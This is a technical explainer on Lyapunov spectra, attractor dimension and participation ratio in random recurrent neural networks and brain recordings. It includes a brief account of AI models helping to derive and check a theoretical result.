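The standard method needs differentiable equations, which are available for a network in a computer but not for a brain or any other system known only from measurements. For such a system, one can try to estimate the dimension from the recorded states. The best-known way is the Grassberger–Procaccia algorithm, which counts the pairs of states closer together than a distance $r$. If the share of such pairs grows as $r^{D_2}$ for small $r$, then $D_2$ is the correlation dimension, one of several measures of how densely the states fill the attractor.

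Estimating dimension from close pairs of recorded states works for the Lorenz system but not for a large chaotic network. Among $n$ states there are about $n^2/2$ pairs, and on an attractor of dimension $D$ roughly one pair in $10^{D}$ is closer than a tenth of the attractor's width. About 15 states are needed to expect one such pair when $D$ is 2.06, 14 billion when $D$ is 20, and $10^{50}$ when $D$ is 100. A reliable estimate needs many close pairs at several distances. Engelken and colleagues call such methods "intractable for high-dimensional systems" for this reason, while the computation needed for the QR method grows only as a power of the network's size.

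Another option is to train a network to imitate the recording and then compute the network's exponents. *Replicating chaotic dynamics from sparse sensors with recurrent latent states* (2026) does this with a reservoir, a recurrent network with fixed random weights and a trained output. After training, the reservoir runs on its own predictions. It has one exponent for each of its variables, and it has far more variables than the recorded system, so at most a few of its exponents can describe that system.

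## What do the spectra of random networks show?

In 1988, Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers derived the onset of chaos at $g=1$ and the largest Lyapunov exponent for the standard random network. They left the rest of the spectrum as an open problem, but argued that the number of positive exponents must be "macroscopic, i.e., proportional to N" (quoted in Clark), because nearby trajectories separate exponentially in the theory of an infinitely large network.

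Engelken, Wolf and Abbott computed the full Lyapunov spectrum numerically, and in October 2026 Clark derived it for infinitely large networks.

### The onset of chaos

Below $g=1$ the spectrum is easy to work out. A large network falls silent, so every current $h_i$ is zero, every slope of the tanh curve is 1, and the Jacobian never changes. If time is in units of $\tau$, each exponent is the real part of an eigenvalue of the weight matrix $J$, minus 1 for the leak. The eigenvalues of a large random matrix of this kind spread evenly over a disc of radius $g$ in the complex plane, a result known as the circular law. Their real parts therefore follow a semicircle, and the density of exponents is

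$$\rho(\lambda)=\frac{2}{\pi g^2}\sqrt{g^2-(\lambda+1)^2}.$$

At $g=0.8$ the exponents run from −1.8 to −0.2. At $g=1$ the upper edge reaches zero, and the silent state loses its stability.

Above $g=1$, activity grows until the flattening of the tanh curve limits it. Mean-field theory describes the resulting activity by replacing the summed input from thousands of units with a random Gaussian signal. The statistics of that signal must match the outputs that units receiving it would produce.

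The theory shows that chaos is weak near its onset. Just above the onset, the largest exponent grows as $(g-1)^2/2$, and the activity fluctuates on a time scale of $\sqrt3/(g-1)$, about 17 time units at $g=1.1$. Wang gives the largest exponent as 0.012 at $g=1.2$, 0.047 at $g=1.5$ and 0.176 at $g=2.5$, so a small disturbance at $g=1.5$ still takes about 21 time units to grow by a factor of $e$. At very strong coupling, the largest exponent grows only as $\log g$.

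### Chaos that grows with the network

In the 2023 journal version of their paper, Engelken and colleagues computed full spectra at $g=10$ for networks of different sizes. They plotted each exponent against its rank divided by $N$, so every curve runs from the largest exponent at the left edge to the smallest at the right. The curves for 200, 500 and 10,000 units lay on top of one another.

If the curve keeps its shape, a network twice as large has twice as many exponents in every part of the spectrum. The sum of the positive exponents doubles, and so does the number of exponents it takes for the running sum to return to zero. Engelken and colleagues found that the entropy rate and the attractor dimension grew in proportion to $N$ over two orders of magnitude, a property called extensive chaos.

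Extensive chaos is common in systems spread out in space, such as turbulent fluids, because distant regions hardly influence one another. Doubling the volume is therefore much like putting two separate systems side by side. A random network has no distant regions, because every unit connects to every other. Some systems with global coupling have chaos that is not extensive, so extensive chaos in random networks was not guaranteed.

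Because attractor dimension is extensive, meaning it grows in proportion to the number of units, small simulations can be used to predict the dimension of larger networks. If a network of 1,000 units has an attractor dimension of 80, a network of 10,000 units with the same coupling strength should have a dimension of about 800. This rule works poorly near the onset of chaos, where only a few exponents are positive even in a spectrum of 4,096, so one more or one fewer noticeably changes the result.

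The instability also involves much of the network at once. Engelken and colleagues measured how many units contribute to the direction in which disturbances grow fastest. At every coupling strength they tried, the effective number at any moment was about $N/3$, the value expected if the direction's components are independent Gaussian numbers. The units that contribute most are not the same ones over time. In sparse networks of spiking neurons, by contrast, the number of units involved has been found to grow more slowly than the network.

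The attractor has many dimensions, but far fewer than the state space. In continuous time, its dimension peaks at less than 10 percent of $N$. Independent units would fill far more of the state space, so the units do not act independently, even though the currents of any two units are nearly uncorrelated in a large network.

### Why the spectrum is symmetric

In continuous-time networks, the spectrum is approximately symmetric about $-1/\tau$. The largest and smallest exponents add up to about $-2/\tau$, as do the second largest and second smallest, and so on.

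To see why, separate the leak from the rest of the dynamics. The leak shrinks every disturbance at the rate $1/\tau$. If we write a disturbance as $v(t)=e^{-t/\tau}w(t)$, the remaining factor obeys

$$\tau\,\frac{dw_i}{dt}=\sum_j J_{ij}\,\mathrm{sech}^2(h_j)\,w_j .$$

Running this equation backwards in time only changes the sign of the weights. The weights come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, so $-J$ is as likely as $J$, and in a large network the spectrum does not depend on which matrix one draws. The growth rates of $w$ must therefore be the same forwards and backwards. Running time backwards also turns every growth rate $\mu$ into $-\mu$, so the rates must come in pairs $\pm\mu$. Adding the leak back gives exponents of $-1/\tau\pm\mu$.

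This argument assumes that the backward and forward dynamics produce trajectories with the same statistics. Engelken and colleagues consider this justified here because the weight distribution is symmetric, but it is not true of networks in general. The spectrum's symmetry is only approximate at finite $N$. For instance, the zero exponent for shifts along the trajectory has no partner at $-2/\tau$. Training can break the symmetry altogether, since a trained network may behave quite differently when all its weights change sign.

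As a consequence, the entropy rate cannot exceed $D/\tau$ nats per unit of time, however strong the coupling. The exponents up to rank $D$ sum to zero, so the negative ones must cancel the positive ones. These exponents all lie in the upper half of the spectrum, where symmetry keeps them above $-1/\tau$, so each negative one can cancel at most $1/\tau$.

### Why stronger coupling can lower the dimension

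As the coupling strength $g$ increases, the largest Lyapunov exponent keeps rising, but Engelken and colleagues found that the attractor dimension and the entropy rate both peak and then decline.

The decline comes from saturation. As $g$ grows, a unit's typical input current grows in proportion, so most of the time it is well into the flat part of the tanh curve, where the unit blocks disturbances. At $g=100$, mean-field theory predicts that only about 1 percent of units have an input current within 1 of zero at any moment. These units pass disturbances on through very strong weights, so the largest growth rate increases. But because fewer units pass disturbances on, a disturbance can grow in fewer independent directions.

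The peaks occurred at the same coupling strengths in networks of 2,000 and 3,000 units, so they are not caused by small network size. Size does affect the largest exponent, which flattens at very large $g$ in finite networks, but less so in larger ones.

In the introduction to the 2020 preprint, Engelken and colleagues wrote that both quantities "saturate with coupling strength", although their abstract reported a decrease far from the onset. The discussion section of the 2023 version still describes the quantities as saturating, but simulations added in that version at large $g$ clearly show that they peak.

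Engelken and colleagues also simulated networks of 4,000 inhibitory threshold-linear units with a constant excitatory input. Both quantities peaked in these networks too, at lower coupling strengths than in the tanh networks, so the peaks do not require an upper limit on a unit's output. The number of positive exponents again fell faster than the leading ones grew, and the spectrum was not symmetric.

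Clark's calculations, which cover continuous time and time steps of 0.25 and 0.5, agree on the dimension, which levels off at strong coupling and, at a time step of 0.5, has a visible maximum near $g=10$. The entropy rate, however, rises throughout the range of $g$ that Clark plots, as do measures of dimension based on the variance of the activity. This is consistent with the peak in entropy that Engelken and colleagues saw only at very large $g$. So over a wide range of coupling strengths, stronger coupling can make a network produce information faster even though its attractor's dimension has stopped growing or begun to shrink.

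### The effect of the time step

A coarse time step can make a simulated network much more chaotic than the continuous network it approximates. Engelken and colleagues varied the step in networks of 1,000 units at $g=10$. As the step grew, the largest exponent changed only moderately, first falling and then rising. The entropy rate and the dimension increased strongly, mainly because more exponents became positive.

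The bottom of the spectrum drops as the time step $\delta$ grows. The average exponent, which is −1 in continuous time when $\tau=1$, is about −1.39 at $\delta=0.5$, and the spectrum loses its symmetry. At $\delta=1$, no leak term carries a saturated unit's state from one step to the next, so disturbances to saturated units vanish almost immediately and the lowest exponents become extremely negative.

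Someone who checked only the largest exponent could conclude that a coarse step was accurate enough, while the dimension was badly wrong.

### A network whose spectrum fits in one line

At $\delta=1$, one small change makes the whole spectrum simple enough to write down. Engelken and colleagues replaced the tanh with a "hard tanh", which passes its input through unchanged between −1 and 1 and cuts it off outside that range. Its slope is always either 1 or 0, so a unit either transmits a disturbance fully or blocks it. Let $p$ be the average fraction of units that are unsaturated. Then

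$$\lambda_i=\lambda_1+\tfrac12\log\!\left(1-\frac{i}{pN}\right)\quad\text{for } i<pN,$$

and the remaining exponents are $-\infty$.

A quick argument using the QR method shows where this comes from. Suppose each step multiplies the vectors by a new random matrix acting on the $pN$ unsaturated units, with entries of variance $g^2/N$. The image of the first vector has $pN$ random components, so its squared length is about $g^2p$, and the largest exponent is $\log(g\sqrt p)$. The image of the second vector is as long, but making it perpendicular to the first image removes one of its $pN$ dimensions. The image of the $i$-th vector loses about $i$ dimensions, which multiplies its squared length by $1-i/(pN)$. Half the logarithm of that factor is the last term in the formula.

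The real network uses the same weights at every step, so the matrices are not independent. But at $\delta=1$ the correlations between successive Jacobians become negligible in a large network. The formula closely matched simulations of 4,000 units.

Adding up the positive exponents gives the entropy rate per unit,

$$\frac HN=p\left(\lambda_1+\frac{e^{-2\lambda_1}-1}{2}\right),$$

and finding where the running sum returns to zero gives the dimension,

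$$\frac DN=p\left(1-\frac{2\lambda_1-1}{W_{-1}\!\left[(2\lambda_1-1)e^{2\lambda_1-1}\right]}\right).$$

The Lambert function $W$ is the inverse of $we^w$. It has two branches for negative arguments, and the formula uses the lower one, $W_{-1}$. The other branch, which most software returns by default, gives a dimension of zero. The formula holds when $\lambda_1$ is below ½. Above ½, the running sum is still positive after all the finite exponents have been added, so the dimension is $pN$.

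For a network with $N=1000$ and $g=1.1$, mean-field theory gives $p\approx0.9$ and $\lambda_1\approx0.04$. These rounded values imply about 69 positive exponents, an entropy rate of about 1.4 nats per step, and an attractor dimension of about 137. The attractor is high-dimensional even though the network is barely past the onset of chaos and a disturbance takes about 25 steps to grow by a factor of $e$.

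For small $\lambda_1$, the paper gives $D/N=2p\lambda_1=2p(g-g_{\text{crit}})$, where $g_{\text{crit}}$ is the coupling strength at which chaos begins. The middle term should be $4p\lambda_1$, which follows from expanding the full expression for the dimension. The right-hand side is correct, because $\lambda_1\approx(g-g_{\text{crit}})/2$ near the onset. In the example, $4p\lambda_1N$ is 144, close to the full result, while the printed $2p\lambda_1N$ would give 72.

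The hard-tanh formulas also show the effect of saturation in numbers. These values are for a large network with no input:

| $g$ | Unsaturated fraction $p$ | $\lambda_1$ per step | Fraction of exponents above zero | $D/N$ | $H/N$ (nats per step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.057 |
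| 10 | 0.08 | 1.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.050 |

From $g=2$ to $g=5$, the dimension falls by more than half while the entropy rate rises by about 70 percent. There are fewer unstable directions, but each is much more unstable. By $g=10$, the loss of unstable directions outweighs the greater instability of those that remain, and the entropy rate is falling too.

### Why the full spectrum was harder to derive

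In an ordinary continuous-time tanh network, activity changes smoothly, so the Jacobian is similar from one moment to the next. This similarity affects the spectrum, so the calculation cannot be simplified by treating the Jacobian as a new random matrix at each step.

Wang and Wei Dai found that the number of positive exponents depends on how fast the tanh slopes change. They took histories of the slopes that mean-field theory predicts at $g=1.3$ and replayed them at different speeds in the equation for small disturbances, with 4,096 units and a fixed weight matrix. On average, 10.0 exponents were positive at normal speed and 2.5 at three times that speed. The Jacobian at any single moment has the same statistics at both speeds, and the average exponent is −1 at both. The number of unstable directions therefore cannot be determined from the statistics of the Jacobian at single moments.

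The largest exponent also depends on how strongly a unit's slope at one time correlates with its slope at another. Mean-field theory provides this correlation. The rest of the spectrum depends on the whole history of the slopes and on the weights being the same at every moment.

### Clark's derivation

Clark's solution has three parts, and the first turns finding the spectrum into a counting problem. Let $F(s)$ be the fraction of exponents below $s$. Knowing $F(s)$ for every $s$ is the same as knowing the spectrum. Multiplying the Jacobian at every step by $e^{-\delta s}$ lowers every exponent by $s$, so the exponents that started below $s$ become negative. $F(s)$ is therefore the fraction of directions that decay after this rescaling.

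We can count them by considering a disturbance that receives a single kick $w$ on a timeline infinite in both directions. Many histories of the disturbance are consistent with that kick, but only one has a finite total size. In that history, the part of the kick along decaying directions appears at the kick and then dies away. The part along growing directions would blow up if it continued, so an opposite disturbance builds up beforehand and the kick cancels it exactly.

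Just after the kick, only the decaying part of $w$ remains. The matrix that takes $w$ to this part is a projector onto the decaying directions, so its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) is the number of those directions. Dividing the trace by $N$ gives $F(s)$ exactly for a network of any size, provided that $s$ is not one of the exponents. For example, with one growing and one decaying direction, the trace is 1 and $F(s)=1/2$.

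The second part puts the condition of finite size into a form that a theory of individual units can handle. Write $V$ for the whole history of the disturbance, $I$ for the kick, and $KV$ for the amount by which the history departs from the shifted dynamics at each step. Clark chooses the history that minimises

$$\lVert KV-I\rVert^2+\eta^2\lVert V\rVert^2 .$$

The first term penalises departures from the dynamics and the second penalises large disturbances. For any positive $\eta$ there is exactly one minimum, which approaches the history from the first part as $\eta$ shrinks to zero. The minimum satisfies two linked equations, one for a disturbance that runs forward in time and one for an error signal that runs backward.

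The third part solves these equations for large $N$ with the cavity method from statistical physics. Clark adds one new unit to the network and works out how it disturbs the other units and how they act back on it. The new unit's weights are independent of everything the network was doing before, so most of the complicated sums average out to zero. The remaining terms are a Gaussian input, as in ordinary mean-field theory, and two functions of time that summarise how the network returns the unit's own forward and backward signals to it. The new unit is statistically no different from the rest, so averages over it must reproduce those two functions, and Clark only has to solve a problem about one unit instead of thousands of interacting ones.

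Solving the one-unit problem still requires a computer. Clark sampled 1,024 to 4,096 slope histories at a time, computed the unit's response to each, averaged the responses to update the two functions, and repeated this while lowering $\eta$ in steps.

The theory reproduces the known spectrum of the silent network and the known largest exponent of the chaotic one. Clark also compared it with simulations of 4,096-unit networks at $g=3$ and $g=5$, with time steps from 0.05 to 0.5. The predicted and simulated spectra agreed closely across their whole range, as did the predicted and simulated dimensions and entropy rates over a wide range of $g$. In the theory, $F(s)$ tends to a fixed curve as $N$ grows, which implies extensive chaos, previously extrapolated from simulations.

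Clark's derivation assumes that taking two limits in either order gives the same answer. The exact count requires taking $\eta$ to zero in a network of fixed size, and then making the network infinitely large. The cavity method makes the network infinite first, at a fixed $\eta$. Physicists routinely make the same assumption for random matrices. The match with simulations supports the assumption, but nobody has proved it for this network.

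### What the AI models contributed

Clark had thought the full spectrum could not be derived analytically. Ashok Litwin-Kumar, a neuroscientist, suggested the problem as a target for AI. Clark then gave it to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in a session where the model had already derived other results about random networks. After 100 minutes without human input, the model produced a derivation whose predictions matched simulations.

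That first version relied on a theorem by Christopher Deninger, which expresses the sum of the positive exponents as a kind of determinant of an infinitely large operator. Clark found it "complicated and somewhat mysterious", because it did not show directly why the calculation counted exponents. While going through it with GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Clark found that the argument about growing and decaying directions could replace the determinant. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote all the code, made the figures and checked the derivation's steps numerically.

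Wang, working with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, reached an overlapping result at about the same time and learned of Clark's work only late in preparing the paper. This derivation also uses Deninger's theorem and makes the same kind of assumption about limits. Its predictions for $g=2.5$ were fixed before the simulations that tested them. At the coupling strengths tested, the predicted fraction of exponents above any threshold was within 0.018 of the simulated fraction. A later refinement at $g=2.5$ brought the predicted entropy rate and dimension within 3 percent of the simulated values, but it was made after the simulation results were known.

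Agreement between the two papers makes an algebraic mistake less likely. It says less about the exchange of limits, because both depend on it.

### Random networks with memory cells

The theory covers units with a single variable each. LSTM units also have a memory cell, and the evidence for them is numerical. Engelken and colleagues computed spectra for untrained LSTMs with 2,000 units while varying the bias of the forget gate, which sets the fraction of a cell's value that survives each step. A larger bias pushes this fraction towards 1, so the cells hold their values for longer.

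As the bias increased, the upper half of the spectrum moved towards zero and the lower half dropped to very negative values. The entropy rate fell because the positive exponents shrank, but the attractor dimension rose.

The trends differ because the dimension also depends on how quickly the negative exponents cancel the positive ones. A hypothetical network with ten exponents of 0.1 followed by many of −0.5 has an entropy rate of 1. Two negative exponents bring the running sum back to zero, so the dimension is 12. If the exponents all move closer to zero, with ten of 0.02 followed by many of −0.005, the entropy rate drops to 0.2, but cancelling it takes 40 negative exponents, so the dimension rises to 50.

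A high attractor dimension in an LSTM can therefore come mostly from slowly fading memory, with very little chaos. Both quantities varied considerably among the ten random networks at each setting, so the trend holds for the median network but not necessarily for every one.

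## How does attractor dimension differ from other measures of dimension?

Neuroscientists usually measure the dimension of neural activity with the participation ratio, which they compute from the variances and correlations of the units. The participation ratio can be far above or far below the attractor dimension of the same network.

### Counting linear directions

Suppose we record a network's activity for a long time and compute its covariance matrix, which has each unit's variance on the diagonal and each pair's covariance elsewhere. Its eigenvalues $\kappa_1\ge\dots\ge\kappa_N$ are the variances of the activity along $N$ perpendicular directions, the principal components. The participation ratio is

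$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\kappa_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\kappa_i^2}.$$

If $D$ directions share the variance equally and the others have none, the participation ratio equals $D$. It is lower if some of those directions have much more variance than others. The participation ratio is therefore a rough count of the linear directions the activity spreads over.

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the participation ratio with the rank of the matrix, which counts every nonzero eigenvalue. Adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the rank by 1 but hardly changes the participation ratio. The eigenvalues often fall off smoothly, with no clear cutoff, and the participation ratio then reflects how quickly they decay (*Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks*, 2024). For example, eigenvalues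 proportional to $e^{-i/\ell}$ give a participation ratio of about $2\ell$ when $\ell$ is large.

A single number can't describe the whole shape of the activity. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two populations with eigenvalues 7, 7, 1 and 9, 3, 3. Both have a participation ratio of 2.27, but the activity is shaped like a pancake in the first and a cigar in the second.

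### Intrinsic and embedding dimension

The participation ratio measures embedding dimension, the number of linear directions that the activity occupies. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) distinguishes embedding dimension from intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of continuous variables needed to specify a point on the surface or curve where the activity lies. A ring has an intrinsic dimension of 1 because one angle specifies any point on it. Its embedding dimension is 2 if the ring is flat and higher if it is warped.

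Jazayeri and Ostojic describe such a ring in the recorded activity of mouse neurons that track which way the animal's head is pointing. The position on the ring matched the head's direction, but the ring was so twisted that its embedding dimension was much larger than 1. In the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex of navigating mice, much of the activity lay on a surface with an intrinsic dimension of about 3, and two of those dimensions corresponded to the animal's position.

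Attractor dimension, intrinsic dimension and correlation dimension all stay the same when the attractor bends or twists. Correlation dimension describes how the number of close pairs of states falls as the distance that counts as close shrinks. Intrinsic dimension describes a set of states, regardless of what produced them, whereas attractor dimension describes the dynamics. For example, a network might store 360 compass headings as separate stable fixed points arranged in a ring. A ring fitted to pooled recordings from all 360 has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but the attractor dimension is 0 because the network stays still whichever heading it holds.

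### Two systems in which the measures disagree

A closed loop can have a participation ratio as large as we like. Let an angle $\theta$ advance at constant speed, and let a network with $2k$ variables settle onto the loop

$$(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos2\theta,\ \sin2\theta,\ \dots,\ \cos k\theta,\ \sin k\theta).$$

Over a full cycle, each variable has a variance of ½ and no two variables are correlated, so all $2k$ eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are ½ and the participation ratio is $2k$. The motion is still a limit cycle, so its attractor dimension is 1. With 50 harmonics, the activity spreads evenly over 100 linear directions, although one angle describes it completely.

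To get the opposite result, take 100 unconnected units that each run their own copy of the doubling map, which sends a number to the fractional part of its double. Every exponent is $\log 2$, so no volume shrinks and the activity fills a 100-dimensional cube. The attractor dimension and the participation ratio are both 100. Now shrink the output of 99 of the units to a hundredth of its size. In units of the large unit's variance, the eigenvalues are now 1 and 99 copies of 0.0001, and

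$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{(1+0.0099)^2}{1+99\times10^{-8}}\approx1.02 .$$

The attractor dimension is still 100, because rescaling the outputs is an invertible change of coordinates.

| System | Attractor dimension | Correlation dimension | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop with 50 harmonics | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 chaotic units of equal size | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same units, 99 of them shrunk | 100 | 100 | 1.02 |

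### How the measures compare in random networks

Engelken and colleagues computed the attractor dimension and the participation ratio for the standard random network with 1,000 units. Only the participation ratio depended on whether they used the input currents $h_i$ or the firing rates $\tanh(h_i)$. It was higher for the firing rates because the tanh curve flattens, which removes variance from the directions that have the most and leaves it more evenly spread. According to *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2025), the two participation ratios agree only in a linear network.

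At strong coupling, both participation ratios levelled off at different values, while the attractor dimension declined slightly from its peak. Engelken and colleagues concluded that the participation ratio can underestimate or overestimate the attractor dimension. They also warned that one can grow in proportion to $N$ without the other doing so, although both grow that way in this network.

Clark, Abbott and Litwin-Kumar (2022), in *Dimension of Activity in Random Neural Networks*, derived the participation ratio for infinitely large networks. Ordinary mean-field theory cannot provide it, because it treats the units as independent, which would make the participation ratio equal to $N$. The correlation between two units is indeed tiny, of order $1/\sqrt N$. But the denominator of the participation ratio is the sum of all the squared entries of the covariance matrix. There are about $N^2$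 pairs, each contributing a term of order $1/N$, and together they matter as much as the $N$ variances on the diagonal. To calculate them, Clark and colleagues added two units to the network and worked out how the rest of the network makes them covary. The result is

$$\frac{\mathrm{PR}}{N}=\frac{C^2}{C^2+\psi},$$

where $C$ is the variance of a unit and $\psi$ is $N$ times the average squared covariance of a pair.

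As the coupling strength grows without bound, the participation ratio approaches 6.02 percent of $N$ for the inputs and 12.6 percent for the firing rates. In a network of 10,000 units, a typical correlation of only about 0.026 between two units, which would be hard to notice in any one pair, is enough to reduce the participation ratio from 10,000 to the firing-rate limit of 1,260. This limit is also higher than the attractor dimension in continuous time, which always stays below 10 percent of $N$.

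Near the onset of chaos, the participation ratio is far smaller. Clark and colleagues found that it grows as $N(g-1)^3/4.27$ for both inputs and rates. At $g=1.1$ that is about 0.02 percent of $N$, while about 1.6 percent of the directions around the silent state are unstable. Most of those unstable directions therefore contribute very little variance once the network is active.

A conjecture by Engelken and colleagues gives an estimate of the attractor dimension in the same range. It holds that just above the onset the exponents still follow a semicircle centred on −1 (with time in units of $\tau$), but a slightly wider one, with its upper edge at $\lambda_1$. Close to that edge, a fraction $0.60\,u^{3/2}$ of the exponents lie within a distance $u$ of the top, and on average they lie $0.6u$ below it. These exponents sum to zero when $0.6u=\lambda_1$, and the attractor dimension is the number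 of exponents in that sum. Since $\lambda_1\approx(g-1)^2/2$, the dimension is about $0.46\,N(g-1)^3$. It grows with the same power of $g-1$ as the participation ratio but is about twice as large. The factor of two is rough because it depends on how accurate the conjecture is at the very edge of the spectrum.

Clark's 2026 theory can be used to plot the attractor dimension and both participation ratios against $g$ without simulating a network. The participation ratios keep rising where the attractor dimension levels off, and their curves agree closely with simulations of 16,384 units.

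More fundamentally, Clark points out that in large networks, the covariance matrix of the chaotic network matches that of a linear network with the same weights that receives random noise. The linear network is stable, with a negative largest Lyapunov exponent. Neither the participation ratio nor any other quantity computed from the covariance matrix can therefore distinguish the chaotic network from a stable network that filters noise.

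Attractor dimension and the participation ratio often rise and fall together in random networks. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) compares them in networks of 1,000 units whose weights include a few very strong ones. Near the onset of chaos, both measures were lower when the distribution of weights had heavier tails. In *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026) use the participation ratio partly because they expect the two measures to be similar in random networks. That is reasonable if a factor of two doesn't matter. But the measures are similar because random weights don't give any unit a special role or any direction a special size. The examples of the loop and the unequal units show that the measures need not be similar in a network with more structure.

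### Which measure suits which question

The main advantage of the attractor dimension is that it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of variables. In the doubling-map example, changing the scale of the outputs moved the participation ratio from 100 to 1.02, although nothing about the dynamics had changed. Anyone who reports a participation ratio has to say whether it describes input currents, firing rates or normalised firing rates, because each choice can give a different number. The participation ratio also uses only correlations between pairs, so it can miss low-dimensional structure in higher-order correlations. In the loop example, all the variables are uncorrelated, yet the first two determine all the others.

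The drawback of the attractor dimension is that it counts a direction however small the fluctuations along it are. Suppose each of the 100 units in the example has measurement noise a tenth as large as the big unit's fluctuations. The noise is ten times as large as the fluctuations of the 99 small units, so at any one moment almost all the readable information comes from the big unit. The participation ratio of 1.02 describes this much better than the attractor dimension of 100.

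Variance also affects how well a linear readout, a weighted sum of the units' activity, can recover a signal. A readout can use large weights to amplify a small signal, but it amplifies the noise by the same factor. Jazayeri and Ostojic describe linear readout as a dominant hypothesis about how brain areas extract information from one another. If the hypothesis is right, a higher embedding dimension makes it easier to read out different variables without interference, though too high a dimension can make it harder to generalise to new situations.

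This argument has limits. Jazayeri and Ostojic see no prior reason to assume that higher brain areas use the linear decoders that experimenters fit. A direction with low variance can also matter, because the network's dynamics may later amplify a small difference along it into a large one. A positive Lyapunov exponent measures this amplification, which the covariance matrix at a single time does not show.

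Noise can distort the participation ratio too. If 1,000 neurons share one signal with a total variance of 1, the participation ratio is 1. Adding independent noise with a variance of 0.001 to each neuron raises it to about 4, because the total variance of the noise equals that of the signal.

### What brain recordings can deliver

Nobody can measure a cortical circuit's attractor dimension without its equations if that dimension is high. Intrinsic dimension is easier to estimate when it is low, as with the head-direction ring, but noise tends to push the estimates up. A common method, TwoNN, uses the distances from each state to its two nearest neighbours, and noise affects such short distances most. In a simulated test by Chun and colleagues, TwoNN greatly overestimated the dimension. Their own method, which computes a corrected participation ratio within small neighbourhoods, recovered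 the right value. It gave a much lower dimension than TwoNN on recordings from macaque visual cortex.

The participation ratio of a whole population requires far less data, but short recordings of few neurons underestimate it. For $P$ independent samples of $Q$ neurons, Chun and colleagues derive the approximate rule

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}}\approx\frac1P+\frac1Q+\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}.$$

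For example, if the true value is 50, the estimate from 200 samples of 100 neurons would be about 29. This bias arises because the usual formula multiplies some measurements by themselves, which makes chance fluctuations look like real structure. Chun and colleagues remove most of it by averaging only products of measurements from different samples and different neurons. They also use two repeats of each stimulus to correct for noise. In recordings from mice, macaques and humans, their estimate changed least as they reduced the number of neurons or images, although the true value for a brain is unknown.

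In a recording of ongoing activity, successive moments are not independent samples. Zhao and colleagues show that the number of independent samples is roughly the recording time $T$ divided by the time $\tau_c$ over which activity stays correlated. For recordings much longer than $\tau_c$, their formula reduces to

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_T}\approx\frac{\tau_c}{T}+\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_\infty}.$$

In cortex, $\tau_c$ is often about 100 milliseconds, and a reaching movement lasts about a second, so $T/\tau_c$ is about 10. A true participation ratio of 20 would then be measured as 6.7, one of 100 as 9.1, and an infinite one as 10. Measuring a true value of 100 to within 10 percent would require the animal to keep doing the same thing for about 90 seconds.

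Zhao and colleagues compared their random network with recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of monkeys reaching in eight directions. For time windows longer than $\tau_c$, the network's participation ratio could be as low as the recordings'. Low dimension is therefore not evidence of specially organised wiring. Nor is it evidence of random wiring, because the model's possible values at these durations cover a range of only about 3 dimensions and barely differ from those for independent neurons. Zhao and colleagues draw the same conclusion and recommend longer recordings, more neurons and reporting dimension at several durations.

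Longer recordings of spontaneous activity give a clearer picture. Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, analysed 26 sessions from mouse visual cortex with an average of 319 neurons each. They first divided each session into periods of roughly steady activity, then used the exact formula

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{N}{1+v^2+(N-1)(m^2+s^2)} .$$

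Here $N$ is the number of neurons analysed, $v$ is the spread of their variances, $m$ is the average covariance and $s$ is the spread of the covariances, with $v$, $m$ and $s$ each divided by the average variance. If $v$, $m$ and $s$ stay the same as one records more neurons from the same circuit, the formula predicts the participation ratio of a larger sample. With made-up values of $v=1$, $m=0$ and $s=0.05$, the participation ratio is about 109 for 300 neurons and 370 for 10,000, and it never exceeds 400.

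Dahmen and colleagues estimated that the participation ratio in visual cortex levels off within a few thousand neurons, at a value that is low compared with the number of neurons but still at least in the hundreds. They checked the extrapolation on imaging data from mouse frontal cortex, where they correctly predicted the participation ratio of populations of up to 10,000 neurons from samples of 275. They caution that measures that count significant directions without weighting them by variance may not level off in the same way.

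Dahmen and colleagues' explanation for the low participation ratio does not require chaos. In their model, $\mathrm{PR}/N=(1-R^2)^2$, where $R$ measures the strength of the recurrent connections and the network becomes unstable at $R=1$. At $R=0.9$ the participation ratio is only 3.6 percent of $N$, although the network is stable. They infer $R$ above 0.8 in 93 percent of the periods they analysed. A chaotic network can have an equally low participation ratio, so the participation ratio alone is not enough to tell whether cortical activity is chaotic.

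The full set of eigenvalues is a stricter test of a model than the participation ratio. In whole-brain recordings from larval zebrafish, Wang and colleagues found that the participation ratio levels off as the sample grows. They also found that the curve of eigenvalues against rank, with rank divided by the number of neurons, keeps nearly the same shape in a random subset of the neurons. A randomly connected recurrent network did not reproduce this property.

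## What do the numbers mean when a network receives input?

Most trained networks process an input that changes from step to step, such as text or a sensor signal. In the classical theory, the same rule applies at every step, but a network processing text in effect applies a different rule at each character. Two runs of such a network can also drift apart only because they received different inputs, and this separation does not show whether the network is stable.

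In the theory of random dynamical systems, we handle input by fixing one sequence of it. We start many copies of the network from different states, feed them all that sequence, and see whether their trajectories converge.

### Conditional exponents, entropy rate and dimension

Suppose two copies of a network have the same weights and receive the same input, but their states differ by a tiny vector $v(n)$. The Jacobian $M(n)$ determines how this difference changes, just as it does without input. The input adds no term to the equation for $v(n)$ because it is identical in both copies, but it does affect $M(n)$ by changing which states the network visits.

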